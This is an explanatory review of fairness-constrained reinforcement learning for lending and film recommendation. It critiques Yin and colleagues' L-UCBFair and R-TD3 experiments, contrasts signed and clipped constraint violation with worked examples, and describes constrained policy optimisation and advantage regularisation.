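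In the synthetic setting, scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 1 for qualified people and −1 for the rest, whatever their group. An episode lasts 100 rounds, and in each round the policy sets one cut-off per group.

The other setting uses the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American records, with men and women as the groups. A person counts as qualified if they earn more than $50,000 a year. In every round, Yin and colleagues reweight the records to match the current simulated qualification rates and fit a logistic regression to them. Each person's score is their predicted probability of being qualified. Episodes last 150 rounds, and every algorithm starts from the same 16 combinations of qualification rates.

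The second setting uses real records, but the replicator formula still determines how people respond. The assumption that people copy only members of their own group is also hard to believe here, because men and women live in the same households and learn from each other. Raab and Liu had warned that categories such as sex may not match the boundaries within which people copy one another.

### A penalty that rises over the episode

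The second learning agent, R-TD3, adapts a deep reinforcement learning method called TD3. One neural network chooses the cut-offs for each population, and two others estimate the long-run value of that choice. The agent uses the lower of the two estimates to avoid overestimating that value. R-TD3 does not need the linear model that L-UCBFair assumes.

R-TD3 minimises the expected value of

Σ [ (1 − λ_t) × loss_t + λ_t × D_t ], with λ_t = t/H, summed over the H rounds

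At the start of an episode, almost all the weight is on the loss. Halfway through, loss and disparity count equally, and in the last round only disparity counts. Yin and colleagues chose this schedule because enforcing strict fairness rules in every round can lead a population into a bad state. They wanted the agent to have more freedom early on and to be fair by the end.

The objective is described as a time-dependent Lagrangian relaxation, but it is not equivalent to the constraint V_g ≥ c. Its weight on disparity relative to loss is λ_t/(1 − λ_t). With H = 100, this weight is 0.11 in round 10, 1 in round 50 and 9 in round 90. A Lagrange multiplier for a cumulative constraint is the same in every round, and its size depends on c. This objective does not include c, so the weight does not increase when a policy misses the threshold or decrease when it exceeds it.

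The cumulative constraint treats the three ten-round paths from the beginning alike, but the rising schedule penalizes them differently. Path B, whose gap closes early, receives a penalty of 0.20. Path A, whose gap is constant, receives 0.55, and path C, whose gap opens at the end, receives 0.90. The schedule thus discourages the late unfairness that a plain total permits, but it penalizes early unfairness very little.

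When the penalty changes over time, the best cut-offs depend on the round number as well as the population, but under the formula for R-TD3, its policy depends only on the population. L-UCBFair has a separate policy for each round.

### Four short-sighted baselines

Yin and colleagues compared the learning agents with four policies that gradient descent recalculates in every round, without regard to how people will respond:

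- Myopic minimises the current loss.
- Myopic-Fair minimises an equal mix of current loss and current disparity.
- Maxmin minimises the loss of whichever group is worse off.
- Maxmin-Fair mixes that worst-group loss equally with disparity.

In the main experiments, the reward is the share of applicants who are both qualified and accepted (the true positives), with no penalty for lending to someone who will default. Accepting everyone therefore gives the highest immediate reward, and it also gives zero disparity under demographic parity and equal opportunity. This makes it the best choice for all four baselines, with or without a fairness term, even though it does the most damage to qualification rates in this model.

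### Giving up early reward

In the synthetic simulations, the baselines drove both groups towards low qualification rates. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 accepted fewer people at first but drove both groups towards high qualification rates. This happened under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups among the unqualified as well as the qualified. L-UCBFair gave up little immediate reward, at most about 0.1 per round compared with a greedy policy that had no fairness term.

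The payoffs above show why patience works so well here. Suppose both groups start with a qualification rate of 0.5 and the episode lasts 100 rounds.

| Policy | Reward, round 1 | Reward, round 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Cut-off fixed at a score of 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 49.6 |

The stricter policy is ahead by the third round. It involves no learning, since the bank applies the same fixed, demanding cut-off to everybody. With these payoffs, any fixed cut-off above about 0.03 eventually makes nearly everyone qualified. The experiments included no such policy, so they show that a learning agent can beat a bank that lends to everyone, but not that a bank needs a learning agent to avoid the collapse.

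In the synthetic setting with demographic parity, L-UCBFair did worse than the baselines on the fairness measure it was supposed to respect. The plotted disparity reached at most about 0.002 for Myopic-Fair and 0.0006 for Maxmin-Fair, while L-UCBFair's mean disparity fell during training from roughly 0.2 to roughly 0.12. At 0.12 per round, L-UCBFair's disparity would total about 12 over 100 rounds, compared with at most 0.2 for the baselines. With c = 95, for example, the baselines would meet the cumulative constraint and L-UCBFair would miss it by about 7. L-UCBFair did better than the baselines on return and qualification rates.

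In a June 2023 preprint, Yin and colleagues nevertheless describe both the greedy policy and L-UCBFair as having little or no violation in this setting. Randomness may explain part of the difference. Once the population had settled, L-UCBFair's random cut-offs averaged 0.49 for one group and 0.38 for the other. Applicants face the cut-offs drawn in each round, which can be far apart even when their averages are similar.

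### Equal qualification rates

Yin and colleagues also gave both learning agents the goal of qualification-rate parity, which a one-round rule cannot target. In the synthetic setting, both agents equalised the groups' qualification rates at a high level, R-TD3 with a lower average loss. In the preprint, the reward for this test counted all correct decisions, and R-TD3 found a better equilibrium than L-UCBFair did.

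Equal qualification rates alone are a weak test of a policy. The baselines that drove both groups' rates towards zero were also making them more equal, and only the reward distinguishes that outcome from a good one.

A short-sighted bank can also equalise the rates by accident. In Raab and Liu's simulations, where the bank did lose something by lending to unqualified people, a policy that maximised immediate utility separately for each group led both to the same qualification rate, because each group faced the same rule on its own. A single cut-off for everybody left the gap in place. Demographic parity led to what economists call a patronising equilibrium, in which the bank keeps accepting many unqualified members of the weaker group. Raab and Liu also closed the gap without reinforcement learning, by slightly adjusting each group's cut-off in response to the current difference.

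### Weaker results on the Adult data

On the Adult data with the same true-positive reward, both learning agents again produced higher qualification rates and a lower average loss than the baselines. But the immediate gaps in demographic parity could be large, as the colour scales in the plots show.

| Policy | Highest disparity on the scale |
|---|---|
| R-TD3 | 0.81 |
| L-UCBFair | 0.17 |
| Myopic-Fair | 0.07 |
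| Maxmin-Fair | 0.005 |

These are maxima over many possible populations and may not occur on a typical path. During training, L-UCBFair's mean disparity was only about 0.015 to 0.04. R-TD3's figure also doesn't fit the paper's definition of disparity, which is half the squared difference in acceptance rates and so cannot exceed 0.5. If the plot shows the plain difference, R-TD3's largest gap was 81 percentage points, and if it shows the squared difference without the half, the gap was 90 points. Either way, R-TD3 accepted more than four-fifths of one group and less than a fifth of the other in some populations. Yin and colleagues mention "prominent violations" by R-TD3 in the preprint, but the phrase is missing from the published version.

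The baselines also performed worse on the Adult data than they should have. According to the preprint, the relation between score and qualification in these data is so uneven that the greedy policy's cut-offs could look randomly drawn. But with a true-positive reward, accepting everyone maximises immediate reward however uneven the scores are. Gradient descent evidently failed to find this policy, so part of the learning agents' lead may be due to poor optimisation of the baselines.

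Yin and colleagues also tested R-TD3, but not L-UCBFair, with a more realistic reward that counts correct refusals. The reward was true positives plus 0.8 times true negatives, so accepting an unqualified person forfeits the credit for a correct refusal. With synthetic scores, R-TD3 generally brought the population closer to full qualification than the baselines did. Under equalised odds, however, it led some starting populations in the preprint to a worse equilibrium than the greedy policy did. On the Adult data it offered no clear benefit over the baselines. Yin and colleagues call this a negative result and warn that such results are a risk in real deployments.

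In that setting, R-TD3 with its rising penalty reduced cumulative disparity faster than the same agent trained without a fairness term. It did this by moving the groups towards equal qualification rates, and its cumulative loss was higher. This supports using the penalty schedule to trade loss for fairness, but it does not show that the agent could meet a given limit.

### No threshold, and a feature map learned in advance

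Yin and colleagues don't report the value of c for any experiment, so readers can't calculate distortion, which their theorem bounds. They point out that loss and disparity both fall during training, as the theorem requires, but this doesn't show that the bound holds. If c were 95 and mean disparity settled at 0.12, each further episode would add 7 to the distortion, which would then grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

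The threshold may have had no effect on some of the runs. A caption in the preprint says that L-UCBFair used ν = 1 in the synthetic experiments. If the multiplier ν stayed at 1 instead of changing after each episode, the agent was maximising reward plus fairness at a fixed weight, with no constraint to satisfy. The published paper omits this remark and does not report whether ν changed.

L-UCBFair is meant for a bank that can learn only by lending, but Yin and colleagues trained its feature map beforehand on 100,000 observations from a random policy. A bank that changed its cut-offs once a month would need more than 8,000 years to collect that many. Otherwise it would have to generate them in a simulator, but the algorithm is supposed to work without one.

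The neural network also learned only to predict the immediate reward and fairness score from its features. It did not learn the transitions, which Yin and colleagues assume are linear in the same features. They acknowledge that this assumption is stronger than the one in their theorem. It cannot hold exactly in these simulations, because the replicator formula is deterministic and produces a continuous range of next populations, whereas the network's 64 features allow at most 64 next populations. The experiments therefore show what the algorithm can do when its assumptions fail, but they do not confirm the guarantee.

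### Testing on real people

Yin and colleagues concede that nobody can truly validate such methods without deploying them on real populations, which "may be practically and ethically fraught". They add that decision-makers may struggle to justify unfairness or lost utility to the people affected, especially when the guarantees rest on assumptions that may be false. For example, a bank following L-UCBFair would have to tell qualified applicants that it had refused them to give later applicants a reason to qualify.

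Existing datasets offer little help because they record a population at one moment, not how it responds. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) therefore takes only the starting point from real data and invents the responses. One set of its experiments used 20 randomly generated response models, and in seven of them the gap between groups ended up larger than it began. Running L-UCBFair and R-TD3 on a similar range of models would show how much their success depends on the assumption that generous lending discourages people from qualifying. Gohar and colleagues also say the field still needs benchmarks for comparing long-term methods.

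Other studies use replicator dynamics to examine different questions. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) holds fixed a policy that satisfies demographic parity and uses the model of Raab and Liu to check a bound on how quickly disparity can grow as qualification rates change. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), both users and institutions imitate successful strategies. Its baseline simulation starts with an even mix of strategies and ends with every institution using the harsh policy, every good user adapting to it and every bad user faking. The institutions then classify everyone correctly, but good users must make an extra effort to be accepted. Neither paper tests L-UCBFair or R-TD3, and there appears to be no published replication of the 2023 experiments.

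## Fairness shortfalls that cancel between episodes

The guarantee for L-UCBFair limits distortion, in which a surplus in one episode can cancel a shortfall in another. For a single policy, Yin and colleagues define distortion as max(0, c − V_g), so exceeding the threshold counts as zero, but for K episodes they apply this clipping only to the total. The alternative is to clip each episode before adding:

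signed violation = Σ [ c − V_g(π_k) ], summed over K episodes

clipped violation = Σ max( 0, c − V_g(π_k) ), summed over K episodes

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses both signed and clipped violation. It puts an upper limit on costs, so its signs are reversed. Later papers call the signed measure weak or soft and the clipped one strong or hard. A limit on clipped violation also limits signed violation, but the reverse is not true.

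The two lending policies used earlier show how much the measures can differ. Policy A has a return of 10 and a fairness score of 6, policy B has a return of 7 and a fairness score of 9, and the threshold is 8. Suppose a bank repeats a cycle of one episode with A and two with B. The differences from the threshold are 2, −1 and −1, so the signed violation is zero after every cycle. The clipped violation is 2K/3 after K episodes, or 2,000 after 3,000 episodes. The average return is 8, the most that a fair policy can earn, so regret is also zero. If each episode has ten rounds, regret and distortion are both zero even though total disparity was 4, twice the limit, in each of the 1,000 episodes that used A.

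### Why the multiplier keeps switching policies

A Lagrange multiplier ν can produce this cycle. Suppose the bank knows both policies' returns and fairness scores, and in each episode uses the policy with the higher V_r + νV_g. It then uses A when ν is below 1 and B when ν is above 1. With a step size η of 0.01, ν rises by 0.02 after A and falls by 0.01 after B.

| Episode | ν | Policy | Fairness score | Next ν |
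|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | A | 6 | 1.015 |
| 2 | 1.015 | B | 9 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 1.005 | B | 9 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.995 | A | 6 | 1.015 |

A smaller step size makes ν move less, but the bank still uses A a third of the time. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, similarly found in simulations that changing the step size altered the speed of the oscillations but not their size.

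As long as the multiplier ν stays between its lower and upper limits, its total change equals η times the signed violation. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes the multiplier as a memory of the deficit. Keeping ν bounded therefore bounds the signed violation, but not the clipped violation.

L-UCBFair chooses by softmax instead of always taking the best option, which can stop the cycle. If the bank chose between A and B by softmax with α = 5, it would use B two thirds of the time at ν ≈ 1.046. The multiplier could settle there, but in this example only if ηα is below 1. In the L-UCBFair theorem, α grows in proportion to K while η shrinks as 1/√K, so ηα eventually exceeds 1 and the oscillation returns.

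The average of the policies is fair even when the bank alternates between them. If the bank stores all K policies and draws one at random for each future episode, the expected fairness score is c minus the signed violation divided by K, which is 8 in the example. But the last policy may be unfair, as happens when the bank stops learning after 3,001 episodes and keeps its latest policy, A.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to such mixtures because the bank must store every policy and any single policy it draws may badly violate the constraint. Averaging the credit-score cut-offs instead does not solve the problem, because the fairness score of the average cut-offs is generally not the average of the fairness scores.

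### Three kinds of offsetting

A cumulative constraint is meant to let fairness gaps in different rounds of an episode offset each other. This may do nothing for people who apply only in the early rounds, but the bank can at least argue that the early gap helped to close the later one.

Offsetting between trajectories comes from the expectation in V_g. A person who applies once gains nothing from a fairer run that did not happen.

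Offsetting between learning episodes comes from how researchers analyse learning algorithms. It could be defended if the episodes are consecutive decades at one bank, because limiting the signed violation then amounts to a cumulative constraint over all KH rounds, with a threshold of Kc. But a regulator who required a score of 8 in each decade did not agree to a decade at 6. The fairer decades may also be unrelated to the unfair one, and someone who applied only during the unfair decade cannot benefit from them.

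The later surplus does not compensate the disadvantaged group as a whole either. Disparity measures only the size of a gap, so a surplus means that the gap is smaller, not that it has reversed. If group 2 is behind throughout a cycle of A, B and B, its disadvantage adds up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Clipping each episode prevents only the offsetting between episodes, which may change little for applicants. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, a 2023 paper, describes an algorithm that rotates through several policies, then replaces the rotation with a random draw in each episode to avoid cancellation. In the two-policy example, the bank would draw A with probability 1/3 every time. Each episode then has an expected fairness score of 8, and the clipped violation falls from 2K/3 to zero. Yet about a third of the episodes still use A, which treats their applicants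 as badly as before.

Drawing separately in each round helps more. Suppose the rounds do not affect one another, and each has a fairness score of 0.6 under A and 0.9 under B. If the bank draws once per episode, the ten-round total falls below 7 in a third of episodes. If it draws every round, this happens in only about 2 per cent of episodes. The total falls below 8 more often than with a single draw, in 44 per cent of episodes rather than a third, but the shortfall is usually small.

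### Linear programs

Efroni and colleagues showed that a bank can learn with a clipped violation that grows only as √K. Before each episode, the bank solves a linear program over occupancy measures, using the most favourable model consistent with its data. The solution can be a mixture, so the bank need not alternate between A and B.

The chosen policy meets the threshold in the favourable model, so with high probability its true fairness score falls short of the threshold by at most the difference between its estimated and true scores. These differences are never negative when the estimates are optimistic, so they don't cancel when summed. They shrink as data accumulate, and their sum grows as √K. The method requires only that some policy meets the threshold, not that one exceeds it by a margin.

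The drawback is the amount of computation. Suppose the state consists of two qualification rates and the action of two cut-offs, each rounded to 100 levels. With ten rounds, even the smaller of Efroni and colleagues' two linear programs would have about a billion variables, and the bank would have to solve it before every episode. Their Lagrangian methods need much less computation, but the researchers could bound only the signed violation for these methods and left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

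### Changing the penalty

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a first answer with an augmented Lagrangian, which penalises the square of the shortfall. In the notation used here, the bank picks the policy that maximises

V_r(π) − (1/2η) max( 0, ν + η(c − V_g(π)) )²

At ν = 1, the ordinary Lagrangian gives every mixture of A and B the same value. With the squared penalty, only one mixture is best, and it uses B with probability 2/3. If ν starts at 0.9 and η is 0.5, the bank first uses B with probability 0.6. This policy misses the threshold by 0.2, so ν rises to 1, and the bank then uses the right mixture, with B at probability 2/3.

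The clipped violation grows as √K. The squared penalty applies to the whole episode's total, so the bank cannot optimise it round by round in the usual way and must instead solve a series of ordinary problems before each episode. The bank also needs to know a strictly fair policy and its margin, and must start by using that policy for a while.

The 2024 method of Müller and colleagues is cheaper and does not need a fair policy to start from. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

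L(π, ν) + τ × entropy(π) + (τ/2) ν²

Entropy is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. Adding it gives each value of ν a single best policy, which changes gradually as ν changes. The last term pulls the multiplier towards zero, so the update becomes

ν ← (1 − ητ)ν + η(c − V_g)

The two terms damp the oscillations but introduce a small bias. If the entropy term covers a single choice between A and B per episode and τ = 0.1, the process settles on choosing B with a probability of about 0.63. The fairness score is then 7.9 instead of 8. The strength τ must therefore shrink as the number of episodes grows, but this weakens the damping.

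The resulting bound on clipped violation grows as K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, so halving the bound on the average violation takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. A clipped bound also limits how many episodes can miss the threshold by ε or more, because each adds at least ε to the total. With constants set to 1, a √K bound allows at most 200 of 10,000 episodes to miss by 0.5 or more. Under the K^0.93 bound, all 10,000 could miss by that much, and guaranteeing that at most a tenth do would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ episodes.

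The method did better in simulations than its bound suggests. On random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, the unregularised algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the regularised algorithm's oscillations died down. The unregularised algorithm still looked better on the signed measure. Müller and colleagues tuned the settings by experiment because the theoretical ones would have needed many episodes to show a benefit.

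Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduced the rate to √K with a multiplier that takes only two values. It is zero if the policy meets the threshold under an optimistic estimate, and (H + 1)/ξ if not, where ξ is the margin by which the most strictly fair policy clears the threshold. With H = 10 and a margin of 1, the higher value is 11. The combined value is then 10 − 22 = −12 for A, 7 for B and 8 for the best fair mixture. Surpluses add nothing to the combined value, so they cannot offset shortfalls. Because the penalty switches on and off abruptly, the bank needs a learning algorithm that can handle arbitrary changes in rewards between episodes. The method also requires a known margin and finitely many states.

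*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* includes an extension for linear models in which the multiplier's update accumulates only positive estimated violations. This also gives a bound on clipped violations that grows as √K. The policy must still be able to settle on a mixture of A and B. If the bank could only switch between them, a multiplier that never fell would leave it using B permanently, losing 1 unit of return per episode.

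### Guarantees for the last policy

A bank that plans to stop learning and keep one policy needs a last-iterate guarantee, one that applies to the final policy rather than to an average. The method of Müller and colleagues has such a guarantee, but it takes on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates to reduce the error to ε when the learner can evaluate policies exactly. Lu and colleagues reduce this to about 1/ε^3.5 for problems with discounted rewards. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as many updates, instead of 1,024 times as many.

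Learning from real episodes takes longer. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed to reach an error of ε in finite problems from about 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶. With constants set to 1, an error of 0.1 takes a million episodes instead of 100 trillion. The paper also extends the guarantee to linear models, which suit large state spaces.

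These results allow the final policy to miss the threshold by up to ε. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm whose final policy fully meets the threshold with high probability. This takes H²/ξ² times as many episodes as allowing a shortfall of ε, or 100 times as many for ten rounds (H) and a margin (ξ) of 1. The guarantee does not cover people who apply while the bank is still learning.

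### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the continual switching between policies as part of the solution. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weights on the three rewards determine the right policy, because every policy is equally good when both multipliers equal 1, and at other values the best policy breaks at least one requirement.

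They therefore add the multipliers to the state. In training, the robot learns what to do for every combination of location and multipliers. After training, each multiplier keeps changing, rising when the robot has spent too little time in the corresponding region and falling when it has spent more than enough. Over an unlimited run, the time averages meet the requirements with probability one, and the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step can be from its requirement. In a test with four regions and 200,000 steps, all 100 runs met the requirements.

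For a bank, this would prevent shortfalls in one trajectory from being offset by another, because the long-run average meets the limit in the run that actually happens. Shortfalls could still be offset over time, and the guarantee does not cover any fixed number of years. The bank would also need a simulator or a good model to train a policy for every value of the multiplier. Because the multiplier depends on how earlier applicants fared, two people with the same credit record could get different decisions.

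### Meeting the threshold in every episode

The strongest guarantee is V_g(π_k) ≥ c in every episode, which makes both the signed and the clipped violation zero. The method of Kitamura and colleagues, described earlier, achieves this with high probability by using a pessimistic estimate of fairness. Suppose the bank knows that B's fairness score is 9 but knows only that A's is between 5 and 7. It must assume 5, so it uses B with probability 3/4. If A's true score is 6, the mixture scores 8.25 and earns 7.75. That is 0.25 less per episode than the bank would earn if it knew A's score, and the loss continues until it has learned more about A.

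Before this, the best clipped guarantee for linear models came from a 2024 algorithm by Ghosh and co-authors. According to Kitamura and colleagues, its computing time grows as K^H, which is 10⁴⁰ for 10,000 episodes of ten rounds. Their own algorithm avoids this growth, but it handles only one constraint and needs known features and a known strictly fair policy. V_g is still an expected total, so individual rounds and runs can be unfair.

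Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, need neither known features nor a known fair policy, but they guarantee only a clipped bound, which they say does not make every episode safe. Over K episodes, the bound grows as √K for the policies that the algorithm computes, but as K^(7/8) for those policies with exploratory actions mixed in. Halving the second bound's average per episode takes 256 times as many episodes.

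No published work appears to test any of these remedies on a group-fairness problem. Besides the random problems and the monitoring robot, the experiments include a synthetic linear problem by Tran and colleagues, and job scheduling and simulated robot tasks by Zhou and colleagues. A first test could rerun the lending simulations of Yin and colleagues with a stated threshold and report V_g for every episode. This would show whether L-UCBFair's policies alternate and whether damping the multiplier helps.

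## Constrained policy optimisation in recommendation, monitoring, lending and vaccination

A learned Lagrange multiplier changes slightly after each episode, so its value depends on all earlier training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead calculates a new multiplier for each policy update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Constrained Policy Optimization* to train neural networks that control simulated robots. CPO needs sampled trajectories, but not a transition model or the linear features that L-UCBFair relies on. However, it is not guaranteed to find the best fair policy, because each update considers only policies close to the current one.

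### How CPO changes a policy

Suppose a bank has lent under a policy π_k and recorded what happened. It cannot measure the return of a new policy without lending under it, so CPO estimates the return from the old records. The estimate uses advantages. The advantage of an action is the expected gain from taking that action once and then going back to the current policy:

A_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s)

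The estimated change in return from a new policy π, called the surrogate, is

E[ A_r(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

Here the states come from the trajectories of π_k, the actions come from π, and γ is the discount factor. The surrogate adds up what the bank would gain by changing its decisions in one round at a time, with the old policy in all other rounds. It leaves out how new decisions in early rounds change the applicants whom the new decisions in later rounds will face. This omission matters little for small policy changes because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and gradient at the current policy.

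CPO estimates the change in disparity in the same way, with advantages A_D. Let V_D be the discounted total disparity and d its upper limit. The bank then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ]

subject to

- V_D(π_k) + E[ A_D(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ

The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to π_k for the surrogates to be reliable. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Achiam and colleagues set δ = 0.01, which would let a bank that accepts half its applicants raise that share to about 57 per cent in one update.

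A neural network has too many parameters for the bank to solve this problem exactly. CPO therefore treats return and disparity as linear in the change of parameters, x, and the trust region as an ellipsoid:

maximise u·x, subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀFx ≤ δ

The vectors u and b are the gradients of return and disparity, and e is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. It is negative if the policy has room to spare. The matrix F measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's decisions. The solution is

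x = F⁻¹(u − νb) / λ

where ν is the multiplier on disparity and λ keeps the step inside the trust region. With a single constraint, a formula gives both numbers directly.

In a small example, a policy has two parameters, the gradient of the return is u = (3, 4), the gradient of disparity is b = (0, 2), and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1. Increasing either parameter raises the return, but only increasing the second raises disparity.

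| Current total disparity | Step x | Multiplier ν | Change in return | Change in disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 below the limit | (0.06, 0.08) | 0 | +0.50 | +0.16 |
| 0.12 below | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.875 | +0.48 | +0.12 |
| At the limit | (0.10, 0) | 2 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 0.12 above | (0.08, −0.06) | 3.125 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.30 above | (0, −0.10) | none | −0.40 | −0.20 |

In the last row, no step inside the trust region can remove the whole excess. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the return and lowers disparity as far as the trust region allows:

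x = −√( 2δ / (bᵀF⁻¹b) ) F⁻¹b

If the linear approximation is accurate, the next update starts 0.10 above the limit, where an ordinary step can meet the constraint again. CPO checks every proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary.

Achiam and colleagues also prove how far one exact update can overshoot. If the update has a solution, the new policy's total disparity is at most

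d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected disparity advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the possible overshoot is about 5,600ε. If disparity is at most 1 per round, its discounted total cannot exceed 200 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.035. The bound also assumes exact expectations, whereas the practical algorithm uses samples.

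### Learned multipliers and fixed penalties

In the table, CPO's multiplier jumps from 0.875 to 3.125 when the policy goes from 0.12 below the limit to 0.12 above it. By contrast, a learned multiplier with a learning rate of 0.01 would rise by only 0.0012 after an update with an excess of 0.12.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a learned multiplier on simulated robots, one of which earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrow safe zone. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training. The learned multiplier usually led to an acceptable policy eventually, but with large violations during training. In one task the robot behaved acceptably until it learned to run, and the multiplier then rose too slowly to keep it in the safe zone. Starting with a high multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could sharply reduce the return.

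A fixed penalty was even harder to set. For a four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 produced a policy that ignored the safe zone, and with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward. The earlier example with lending policies A and B has the same problem, because no fixed weight singles out the best mixture of the two.

These results do not carry over directly to lending, because each CPO update used 50,000 or 100,000 simulated steps. A large bank could collect that many if each step were one applicant, though it would have to wait for the loans to fall due. If each step were a yearly decision about a whole population, only a simulator could supply the data.

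### Limiting recommendations of popular films

*Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied CPO to a recommender that shows films to users. The groups consist of films, not people. The 20 per cent of films with the most exposure form the popular group, and the rest form the long tail. A long-tail film can move into the popular group if the system recommends it often enough.

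Changing the groups matters because a fixed grouping can create new favourites. In an example from the paper, films A and B are popular, C and D are not, and the recommender must always show one from each pair. If users click on D more than C, the recommender keeps showing D while still classifying it as disadvantaged.

The state is the user's recent history, the action is a list of K films, and the reward is the number that the user responds to positively. The fairness rule limits the ratio of exposures:

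exposures of popular films ≤ α × exposures of long-tail films

Since the two numbers add up to K, this allows at most α′K popular films in a list, with α′ = α/(1 + α). Ge and colleagues add up this cost over a trajectory and set the limit to the discounted sum of α′K. The constraint is therefore cumulative, so a list of obscure films can offset a list of popular ones. It is also one-sided, because a recommender that never showed a popular film would satisfy it.

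The data came from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The smaller dataset has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, and the larger one has 6,040 users, 3,706 films and about a million ratings. In the table, recall is the percentage of a user's held-out films that appear among 20 recommendations.

| Highest popular share allowed (α′) | Popular share, smaller dataset | Recall | Popular share, larger dataset | Recall |
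|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 14.5 | 92% | 8.0 |
| 80% | 66% | 10.4 | 71% | 6.4 |
| 40% | 37% | 3.3 | 61% | 3.7 |

The constraint in the first row has no effect, since a list can never contain more than 100 per cent popular films. Ge and colleagues nevertheless present it as a light fairness constraint and credit it with better group fairness than the baselines, which recommended 91 to 100 per cent popular films on the smaller dataset. Both that improvement and the higher recall must come from the learning method. The best baseline's recall on the smaller dataset was 9.0.

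The last row shows that the constraint failed on the larger dataset, where popular films made up 61 per cent of recommendations against a limit of 40 per cent. Even that limit is loose, since popular films would make up 20 per cent if exposure were proportional to the number of films.

Exposure also remained very unequal between individual films. Ge and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when all films get equal exposure and close to 100 when one film gets all of it. On the larger dataset, tightening the limit from 100 to 80 per cent lowered popular films' share of exposure by 20 percentage points, but the Gini index fell only from 99.3 to 97.4. Most of the exposure taken from popular films evidently went to a few others.

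In a longer test, the recommender made 400 recommendations per user while the groups changed. CPO reached a lower popular share and a lower Gini index than a method that re-ranks lists to satisfy a fairness rule, although its results fluctuated more. The re-ranking method received new group labels only every 100 recommendations and could choose only from candidates that an accuracy-based model had already selected. These limits put it at a disadvantage, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. The ratings were historical, so the experiment could not show whether people's tastes would change if they saw obscure films more often.

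### Changing the advantage estimate

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, wanted a faster method than CPO. They started from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. It clips each change so that the policy moves only a little. Yu and colleagues replaced the advantage A with

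A′ = β₀A − β₁ max(0, D_t − ω) − β₂ max(0, D_t+1 − D_t)

where the last term applies only if D_t > ω. The first penalty is for disparity above a tolerance ω, and the second is for disparity that rises when it is already too high. The idea comes from control theory, where a controller drives an error down and keeps it down.

The formula steers learning towards smaller gaps but does not enforce a limit on their total. It contains no threshold for that total, and its weights stay the same however much disparity accumulates.

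The first penalty also has less effect than it appears to, because D_t describes the state before the decision. The penalty is therefore the same for every action and does not change their ranking. Suppose D_t = 0.20, ω = 0.05 and all three weights are 1. One action has an advantage of 0.10 and raises disparity to 0.24, and another has an advantage of 0.07 and lowers disparity to 0.18. The first penalty subtracts 0.15 from both. The second subtracts a further 0.04 from the first action only, leaving it at −0.09, below the other action's −0.08. In standard policy-gradient theory, a term that depends only on the state cancels out on average, so the first penalty can affect PPO only indirectly, mainly through the clipping. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses the next round's disparity when the measure is the gap in qualification rates, because a decision cannot influence the current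 gap.

The second penalty looks one step ahead. A decision that widens the gap this year and closes it permanently the year after is penalised for the widening and gets no credit for the closing, though a cumulative constraint might well permit it. But when the gap jumps from just below the tolerance to far above it, the penalty does not apply at that step.

### Three simulated tasks

Yu and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. The monitoring and lending tasks come from simulations that D'Amour and co-authors published in 2020 with Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a toolkit for studying the long-term effects of automated decisions. The vaccination task comes from *Fair treatment allocations in social networks* (2019), which considers how to give out vaccines one at a time while a disease spreads. With a single dose and a 50 per cent chance of transmission to each neighbour, it can be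 best to see where the disease goes before using the dose.

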